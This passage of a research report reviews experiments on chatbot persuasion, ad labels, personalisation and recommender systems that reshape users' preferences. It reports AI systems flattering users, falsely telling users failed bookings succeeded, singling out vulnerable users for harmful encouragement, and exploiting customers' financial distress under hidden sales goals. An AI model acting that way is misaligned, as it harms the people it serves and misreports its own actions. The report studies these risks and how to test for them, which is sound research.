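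A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted a randomly chosen provider. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted that provider and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The model and format stayed the same, so the 52.9-point difference between the two versions isolates the effect of the chatbot's objective. This is the cleanest test of that effect among these experiments. Both versions promoted a provider, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would choose with an impartial chatbot.

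Greubel and colleagues also paid ordinary participants a commission to act as advisers. The chatbot outperformed them by 9.9 points when promoting the good provider and 13.6 points when promoting the bad one. Both could chat with the investor and had something to gain or promote, so this comparison comes close to isolating general persuasiveness. The chatbot's longer replies may account for part of its advantage, as in the contest with champion debaters.

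In *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025), people also spent more when they shopped with a chatbot. Each of the 265 participants had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep the change. They were split into four groups, which used ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group, and the group with the steering chatbot spent the most, over €1 more on average. The products people bought had similar user ratings in all four groups, although ratings are a crude measure of quality.

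Comparing the two versions of ChatGPT isolates the effect of the chatbot's objective, but comparing ordinary ChatGPT with search doesn't isolate any of the four differences, because the chatbot also changed which products people saw. According to Zac and Gal, Amazon's search favours best sellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which are often more expensive. This may explain why a chatbot without a sales target raised spending in this experiment, while a chat with neutral text barely affected choices in the book experiment, where both formats used the same catalogue. Some of a chatbot's apparent persuasive power may therefore come from which products it shows.

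A chatbot can also steer people by choosing what to ask them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in a simulation.

In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, an assistant questioned simulated shoppers, and a language model then used their answers to pick a product. Across 40 cases, the model picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question designed to favour the sponsor. Switching to the second question made the choice worse in 12 cases and better in none. This isolates the effect of the assistant's objective when it acts only through questions. Our sleepless woman might end up with magnesium tablets because the assistant asked whether she preferred something plant-based and never asked about her budget. No real shoppers took part, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

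### What "Sponsored" labels do in a chat

In the book experiment, the rate of sponsored choices was 61.2% without the warning and labels and 55.5% with both. The difference of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The warning and labels may therefore have had no effect, or they may have prevented up to a quarter of the sponsored choices.

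Only 39.9% of people in the labelled condition reported any bias, even though they had read a warning and could see the labels. Some may have thought that openly labelled promotion isn't bias. If so, the detection score understates how many people noticed the labels.

A label also marks only the sponsored book, but the chatbot tactics most closely associated with sponsored choices were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. A reader who discounts the praise for the sponsored book may still believe the warnings about the others. The chatbots sometimes even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

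*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested ad labels with people who weren't shopping. Its 179 participants used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group got ordinary replies, another got replies containing product suggestions, and a third got the same kind of suggestions with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. The system inferred each person's interests, demographics and personality from the chat and used these to personalise the advertising.

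About half of the people in the labelled group said they had not noticed the link, and hardly anyone clicked it. People rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, but they trusted the chatbot less when the ads had labels. Comparing the two groups with ads shows the effect of the label. Comparing unlabelled ads with no ads mainly shows the effect of the objective, but the profile came with the ads, so personal fit changed too. The experiment measured impressions rather than purchases, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and had only about 60 people per group.

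Disclosure didn't help investors either. Greubel and colleagues told some of them that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, and the chatbot still steered them about as effectively as one presented neutrally.

Some people gave up their books after the debriefing, so these results don't show that people are indifferent to being steered. A label seems to give them too little information, or to give it in a form they don't use while choosing. Keeping advertising out of the chatbot's own text looks more promising, because the chat with placement and catalogue text sold sponsored books only 26.8% of the time. Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* reports that OpenAI has similarly promised that ads won't alter ChatGPT's replies.

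### Chat with nothing to sell

A chatbot could still be worth some risk of manipulation if it helped people find what they want. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, tested whether one does. In their experiment, 362 residents of New York and New Jersey searched about 4,000 real Ticketmaster events using menus and a search box, a chatbot, or both. Some participants could win a ticket to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to choose well.

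The chatbot did worse than the menus. People who had only the chatbot searched for 3.57 minutes on average, compared with 2.75 for those with menus, and rated their chosen event 5.32 out of 7 instead of 5.88. They also valued it slightly less ($24.97 versus $27.93), though that difference could be due to chance. People with both tools did about as well as those with menus alone. All the interfaces drew on the same events and none had a sponsor, so the experiment isolates the effect of conversation, or at least of chat as a way of searching.

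The problem mainly affected people who had no particular event in mind. Without a menu showing what was on, they asked for things the catalogue didn't contain. They also put their effort into writing requests and then tended to pick one of the first suggestions. That habit could make chat users easier to steer by the order of suggestions, even if the chatbot never argues for anything.

Participants in the book experiment, by contrast, rated chat above search. The chat with catalogue text scored 4.16 out of 5, and search scored 3.85. The search page had no menus for genre or date, so chat may have rated higher only because the search tool was weaker. Participants were no more confident with chat than with search that their chosen book suited them. Neither experiment found that chat led people to better choices.

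### Generated ads on real platforms

The experiments described so far took place in laboratories or on sites the researchers controlled. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) instead ran ads written by language models on Meta's platforms in Britain. The ads promoted a newspaper article to women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. Each audience got a picture without text, a generic text, or one of three texts tailored to the group. One tailored text used the group's style of speech, another added themes the model associated with the group, and the third stressed the parts of the article most likely to interest the group.

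The tailored texts did not significantly increase likes, comments and other engagement. Averaged over the four audiences, 22.1% of people engaged with the tailored ads and 20.5% with the generic ones. A rough interval for this difference is −0.2 to +3.4 points, so a modest gain remains possible. Fewer older adults engaged with the text written in what the model took to be their style (14%) than with the generic text (19%).

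Only this experiment was designed to vary personal fit by itself, and it did so imperfectly. The texts addressed groups of millions of people, and Meta's system chose who saw each ad, so the result mixes the effect of the text with biased ad delivery. When El Fraihi and colleagues specified no audience in a separate test, a text in a style meant for women lowered the share of men among those who saw the ad from 62.7% to 54.4%. Tailored writing can therefore act as targeting even when the advertiser hasn't requested any.

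Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users, has gone further and generates video ads to match people's predicted interests. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe how the system works:

1. A model predicts a string of codes for what a user would like to watch, with separate codes for the content and the style.
2. A language model turns the codes and information about the product into instructions for each shot.
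3. Other programs produce the pictures, sound and effects.
4. The finished video goes into a store, and the platform shows it to anyone whose codes match.

The full system earned 1.87% more advertising revenue than one that used predicted codes to select existing videos. The researchers also found that better codes alone raised revenue by 0.90% when the system still only selected existing videos. Generation therefore added about 1.0187 / 1.0090 − 1 = 0.96%, although the researchers credit it with the whole 1.87%. They give no margin of error for either measured gain.

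A gain of 1% is worth a lot of money on a platform of that size, but it is small compared with the effects of a persuasive chatbot. It also can't be attributed to any one of the four differences. The new videos may fit people's interests better, be better advertisements for everyone, or give the platform more to choose from. People with the same codes can get the same video, so the system is closer to making new videos for very small audiences than for individuals.

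| Experiment | Comparison | Difference isolated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Chat or search page, both with catalogue text | Conversation, with nothing to argue for | +4.4 pp sponsored choices (not significant) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Persuasive or catalogue text in a chat | None alone: objective and text changed together | +34.4 pp sponsored choices |
| Greubel and colleagues | Chatbot promoting the better or the worse fund | Objective | 52.9 pp difference in good choices |
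| Greubel and colleagues | Chatbot or paid human adviser | General persuasiveness, approximately | 9.9 to 13.6 pp in the chatbot's favour |
| Zac and Gal | ChatGPT with or without instructions to steer people to dearer products | Objective | Highest spending with the instructions |
| *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* | Question favouring the sponsor or neutral question | Objective, through questions alone | +30 pp sponsored choices (simulated) |
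| Tang and colleagues | Replies with or without unlabelled ads | Mainly objective, with some personal fit | Higher ratings with ads |
| Allu and Kagan | Chat or menus | Conversation, as a way of searching | Slower and less satisfying |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | Tailored or generic ad text | Personal fit to a group, mixed with ad delivery | No significant gain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Generated or existing videos | None alone | About +0.96% revenue |

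## What happens over time: repeated use and training on users' reactions

Most of the chatbot experiments so far consisted of a single conversation, but many people use the same chatbot for months. In that time it can collect more information about them, and they may come to trust it more. The company can also train the next version on their reactions. Personal data could therefore matter more in the long run than a ten-minute test suggests.

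### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One kept no information between sessions, and another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a profile that a language model had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality.

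In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and more useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on these ratings or on how fast they rose. People rated both personalised versions as much more personalised than the third, so the lack of effect isn't due to their failing to notice the personalisation.

The researchers attribute the rising ratings to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they randomised only the personalisation. Everyone was assigned five sessions, with a new topic each day, so the change of topic could also have affected the ratings. About a tenth of those who started dropped out, and people who were warming to the chatbot may have been more likely to stay.

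After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people using the ordinary version, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that a chatbot puts people off if it seems to know them when they have only just started using it. But on the first day the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it differed from the ordinary version only in its instructions on how to personalise. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of those instructions may explain the gap.

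Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster with the memory version and averaged 3.34, compared with 3.04 without personalisation, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. People using the memory version did not describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more. If the effect is real, a chatbot with memory gradually collects more details it can use to personalise its replies.

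Over the five days, people who used the memory version or the ordinary one became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group showed no decline. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so it replaces human advisers less easily. But the decline also occurred with the ordinary version, which wasn't personalised, so a memory isn't necessary for it.

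The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects of personalisation. The chatbots also had nothing to sell, so the trial shows how memory affects a relationship with a well-meaning adviser.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial with 2,028 British adults. Every weekday for four weeks, each person talked for five to ten minutes to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The versions ranged from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". Relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences of their own, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers added or subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity to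 vary this behaviour in even steps.

They also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed personal matters or government policy. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the cold ones.

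Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with warm versions felt an average of 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also 5.8 points stronger. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. The warm versions did not measurably improve users' emotional or social health.

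For 23.0% of participants, attachment rose over the month while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. That figure is hard to interpret because they sorted everyone by the direction of these two trends, so random variation alone would put some people in this group. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who had a warm version than among those who had a cold one, or one extra person for every 23.

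Memory had much less effect than warmth. It did not detectably change people's health or how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, but it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (by 3.0 points) and AI in general seem more conscious (by 4.5 points). People could easily tell whether their chatbot had a memory, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it didn't.

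Even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, the warm versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. A chatbot can therefore make people feel known without knowing anything about them, and much of that feeling comes from a style that works on people in general.

The fading appeal also matters for training. A company that asks people which version of a model they prefer after one conversation will tend to choose a warm one and overestimate how much users will like it a month later. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Training on short-term approval could explain this trend, but so could deliberate design.

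### How a feed can profit from changing its users

The idea that a system could get better results by changing its users is older than chatbots. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that a company judges by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

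Suppose a feed shows the sleepless woman one clip today and one tomorrow. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a calm clip and a 40% chance of clicking on a frightening one. But seeing a frightening clip makes her anxious, which raises her chance of clicking on another one tomorrow to 80%.

| Clips shown | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total | Total judged by her original interests |
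|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, then calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Frightening, then frightening | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A system that counts only today's clicks shows her the calm clip. One that counts both days equally shows her the frightening clip, even if it has been told nothing about fear, because that clip gets 0.1 fewer clicks today but leads to 0.3 more tomorrow. If tomorrow's clicks count for γ times as much as today's, the system chooses the frightening clip when 0.4 + 0.8γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ is above one third.

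The last column uses an idea from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, and a short-sighted one scored 5.71. When the researchers judged the same recommendations by the users' initial preferences, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one scored 1.99.

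They then trained a long-term recommender that also earned reward for serving users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement score was only 5.28, but its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21. This remedy has a drawback for users too, because people also change for good reasons. If the woman develops an interest in sleep research, a system that still follows her old preferences will serve her badly.

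Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a test for whether a system exploits its influence or merely has it. They compare the real system with the same system trained in an imagined world where recommendations cannot change anyone's preferences. If the two make different recommendations in some situation, the real system is exploiting what they call user tampering. In the example above, frightening clips would have a 40% chance of a click on both days in the imagined world. A system trained there would never choose one, so choosing one in the real world counts as tampering.

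In a demonstration with simulated readers of political posts, a strongly left-wing reader started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Seeing right-wing posts hardened her views, which raised her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to at most 75%. The recommender had 30 posts to show, and it learned to use roughly the first quarter to find out the reader's politics and the second quarter to show mostly posts from the other side, before switching to posts she agreed with.

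If we assume that eight right-wing posts are enough to reach the limit, they would reduce clicks by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. Fifteen left-wing posts afterwards would add 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks.

Krueger and colleagues show that one obvious defence, building a recommender that ignores the future, can fail. They trained programs to maximise only their immediate score, and offered them an action that lost half a point immediately but gained one point at the next step. With ordinary training, the programs almost always avoided that action. But when the researchers trained many copies in parallel and repeatedly replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest, the programs often learned to take it. A company that trains its feed to predict the next click but keeps whichever version has the best monthly figures may be doing something similar.

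All these results come from simulations in which the researchers decided how users would change. Field experiments on real feeds mostly found small effects on attitudes or none, so a strategy of changing users might work much less well in a real recommender than in these simulations. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

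### Learning to please a susceptible minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, extended the argument to language models. They started with a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3. Another language model simulated the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama 3 on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

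In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, it tried to book travel for users, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. When all the users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the drug use and to say that failed bookings had succeeded.

Real users are unlikely to all be so easy to exploit, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage them and gave appropriate advice to the other 98%. The susceptible users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions lacked these cues.

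A calculation with invented ratings shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 20% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 70% of the time. Then the overall approval rates are:

- honest advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 69.0%
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 11.6%
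- honest advice for most and encouragement for the susceptible: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 70.4%

The gain from personalisation is only 1.4 percentage points. As with the frightening advertisement for sleeping tablets, all of it comes from the few people the system harms.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, but this helped little even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

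Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, it led the model to manipulate users more subtly. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

### Approval training in deployed chatbots

Those were small models from 2024 with artificial users, but six months later a version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

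The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of OpenAI's main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because trials with users had gone well. Those trials measured much the same thing as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to revealing its flaws.

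Meta published a more detailed experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on real users.

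A small weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 28 more per 100,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers pushed the reward too far, the chatbot ended its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

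The prediction model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. If the sleepless woman asks whether she can double her dose of sleeping tablets, the right answer is unlikely to get a heart.

Users can reward a model for agreeing with them as well as for being warm. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with GPT-5, which took a random side. People found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little effect, and introverts trusted an introverted version less. Training on ratings like these would push a model towards agreeing with each user. This kind of personalisation needs no stored data, because people usually reveal their opinions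 during the conversation.

Agreeing with users can do harm that their ratings don't capture. Akbulut and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of sycophantic chatbots. In one, sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others, and in the other, repeated exposure made human company less satisfying.

### The same incentive, with more ways to act on it

When their reward depends on people's reactions, recommenders and language models can both gain by influencing people as well as by serving them, but the best-documented cases differ in timing. The simulated recommenders gave up some engagement early to gain more later, while a sycophantic chatbot gets approval immediately and doesn't need to change anyone. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training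 over one or two steps.

Gârbacea warns of "preference laundering", in which a model gradually shifts what people want in a profitable direction while appearing only to satisfy them. This is an argument rather than a finding. The closest evidence is the month-long trial, where regular use of a warm chatbot increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. Nobody had trained that chatbot to increase demand, but a company that rewarded its model for future use could favour the same warm style.

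A language model has more ways to influence a person than a recommender does. A recommender can show a user a frightening clip only if someone has made one and the platform hasn't removed it. A language model can falsely claim that a booking succeeded or suddenly raise concerns about the weather, and when Williams and colleagues filtered out one trick, the model learned another in training. Training also changes how a language model behaves in conversations it has never had before, whereas a recommender learns mostly about particular items. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one situation often carried over to others.

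A feed can also show harmless clips to most users and frightening ones only to anxious people, but outsiders can look up those clips. A chatbot's harmful reply may exist only in conversations with the people it harms, so outsiders may be unable to find it.

Vulnerable users often reveal their weakness themselves. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented situations. In one, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. One model recommended the refund in all 20 trials when it had no hidden goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept the voucher.

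Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the option named in their hidden instructions, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The researchers compared messages that differed in a single sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across the nine open models, telling a model to promote one option increased how often it exploited the customer's situation, by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those without money worries. The corresponding gap for distressed customers was 6.7 points. Customers who said they understood little about the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know it well.

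These models were following instructions and had not learned the behaviour from customers' reactions. The customers were invented, so the experiment measures what the models write, not whether it would persuade real people. Still, it makes the 2024 result more worrying, because many current models can already recognise a vulnerable person and adapt a sales pitch to them, and training on approval would only have to encourage that ability. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the named option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a capable model need not behave this way.

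### What simulated users cannot show

Simulations are good at showing that a training method will find a high-reward strategy if one exists, but they can't show whether real people would reward such a strategy, how many would, or how strongly they would react. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which changing users' preferences would increase reward. The susceptible simulated users in the therapy experiment rewarded harmful advice because their prompts instructed them to.

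Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users to behave like this, and that the targeting showed little sign of weakening even when their share fell below 2%. That seems a reasonable defence, given that Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. But a vulnerable person doesn't necessarily reward harmful advice. Someone tempted to take drugs might be grateful to a chatbot that talked them out of it.

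Real feedback is also much scarcer. The simulated users rated every conversation, whereas Meta's users put a heart on one message in a thousand. If 2% of users are susceptible and react as often as everyone else, a million messages would get about 1,000 hearts, 20 of them from susceptible users. That may be too few for a model to learn from, but a billion messages would get 20,000 hearts from susceptible users.

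Companies train deployed models on users' reactions as one signal among several. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help shape its models, and Meta tested versions trained on heart reactions on the public. Companies also pay people to rate replies. A model usually has no information about these raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on them in general. A user's own conversation contains information about the person giving the rating, which makes it possible to target that person.

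Neither company's account contains evidence that a deployed model learned to single out vulnerable people. The GPT-4o update flattered so many users that complaints followed within days. A model that flattered only one user in fifty would attract far fewer complaints and might still raise the average rating, so the lack of a scandal is weak evidence that no such model exists.

OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with a style whose appeal fades after a few weeks. But in the example of the two clips, frightening the woman was worthwhile only because tomorrow's clicks counted. If a company measured long-term satisfaction by how often people came back, it could reward attachment even as people's enjoyment declined. Asking people how helpful the chatbot has been looks safer, since Kirk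 and colleagues found that people rated warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month.

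## How to test a system for manipulation by personalised text

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation in experiments with people, Anthropic has published results from a simulation, and OpenAI prefers to monitor its models after release. None of the three has reported the separate effects of personal data, memory or a commercial aim on manipulation. Measuring those effects would take a larger experiment that varies each factor separately.

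### Google's threshold and its human studies

Google DeepMind (2025) added a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation to the safety rules for its most capable models, meaning a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while interacting with people, and severe additional harm would reasonably follow.

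Google gives no number for "substantially" and calls the threshold exploratory. "Additional" means in comparison with a world without generative AI. That world would still have recommender systems and targeted ads, so in principle a model counts as dangerous only for what it adds to them. The threshold also covers only direct interactions with the model, so it seems to leave out ads that a model writes and a platform shows to people.

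Google DeepMind (2026) says Google's tests are based on nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro by Akbulut and colleagues. In the health studies, participants who picked sleep as their topic read about two invented supplements. One worked quickly but could leave people groggy in the morning, and the other was slower but safer. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five turns or turned over cards with invented reviews. Afterwards they rated the supplements again and could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. In the finance studies, people divided money between two invented funds, and in the policy studies, they were offered petitions to sign.

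Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, perhaps partly because the cards worked unusually well in health. Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that passes a test on one subject in one country could therefore fail on another subject or in another country.

A second language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was asked to use them, and still in 8.8% when that model was given only a covert goal and told not to deceive.

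These studies did not vary personal data or memory, and the researchers leave highly personalised techniques to future work. Both versions of the model promoted one option, and the cards were one-sided too. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, the studies can't show how much of the effect came from the covert goal. They also compare a persuasive conversation with persuasive reading material, so they can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the text's quality.

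### Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign on its own. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, describes a simulated social media platform on which the model must get past moderators and opposing users. In one scenario, it uses fake grassroots activity to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model that has had less training in refusing harmful requests, because the test is meant to measure what the model can do rather than what it would do.

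Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were too close to the maximum to be informative and the targets were simulated. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card for the November successor, lists another section on influence campaigns.

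The test is meant to capture personalised targeting among other abilities, but an overall score for a campaign doesn't show how much the targeting contributed. The voter scenario's aim is also political, not commercial. Another finding in the September card may matter more to shoppers. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to state something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A shop could exploit that willingness without running a campaign.

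### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in its first safety framework. It dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says persuasion does not fit the criteria but does not specify which ones it fails.

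An obvious possible reason for excluding persuasion is that its harms may not be severe enough. If a chatbot manipulated 100 million people into wasting $20 a year each, they would lose $2 billion a year, about a hundredth of $200 billion. The harm would also build up slowly, and many people could stop using the product or get their money back. Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason, since experiments have measured persuasion many times.

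OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company had not even kept persuasion as a category for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe was more neutral, suggesting in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

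OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

That is a reasonable argument for influence operations, where the evidence may be a pattern across many accounts. It is less convincing for a shopping assistant that steers people towards a sponsor, because each conversation may look helpful and monitoring can't show what the customer would otherwise have bought. To find that out, a company needs a randomised comparison, which it can run before or after release.

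OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports safer responses to harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Such results are useful, but they concern how a model responds to malicious users and don't show whether it manipulates ordinary ones.

### Eight groups

An experiment to answer this report's question needs to vary three things independently: whether the text is selected or generated, whether the system has personal data, and whether its objective is neutral or persuasive. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups.

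Suppose each participant chooses between two real sleep products of about the same price, and the researchers mark one at random as promoted. In the persuasive groups, the system tries to sell the promoted product. In the neutral groups, it tries to help the person choose and isn't told which product is marked.

1. For selected text, a ranking system picks a description of each product from a large pool that people have already written. Without personal data, everyone gets the descriptions that worked best in a pretest.
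2. For generated text, a language model writes the descriptions. Without personal data, everyone gets the model's own best descriptions from the same kind of pretest.
3. With personal data, both systems receive the same profile. The ranking system uses it to choose descriptions, and the language model uses it to write new ones.

Everyone reads a single page of about the same length, so that conversation and sheer volume can't explain the result. These invented figures show how often people in the persuasive groups might choose the promoted product:

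| Text | Without personal data | With personal data | Personalisation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 56% | 58% | 2 pp |
| Generated | 64% | 71% | 7 pp |

The gap between the two personalised systems is 13 points (71 − 58), but only 5 of those points come from writing for the individual instead of selecting for the individual. The model has the other 8 points of advantage even without any data, because it writes better descriptions for everyone. The 5 points are the difference between the two systems' gains from personalisation (7 − 2), which statisticians call an interaction. Researchers who compared only the personalised systems might attribute all 13 points to personalisation.

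In the neutral groups, people should choose the marked product 50% of the time whatever the system does, because the mark is random and the system can't see it. These groups are therefore needed mainly to measure other outcomes, such as how many false claims a model makes when it isn't selling anything.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a control that the heart-rate study lacked, in which the model would get the usual instructions to personalise but another participant's profile. The second would repeat the experiment with a chatbot after several sessions, with and without giving the chatbot access to what people had said in earlier ones. This would test the effects of memory and conversation, which the single-page experiment leaves out.

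### What to measure

The main outcome is the share of people who choose the promoted product when the goods are real and they can keep any money they don't spend. Ratings are a poor substitute for these choices. The researchers should also ask people beforehand about their budget and anything they want to avoid, then count how often a system sells someone a product that doesn't meet those requirements.

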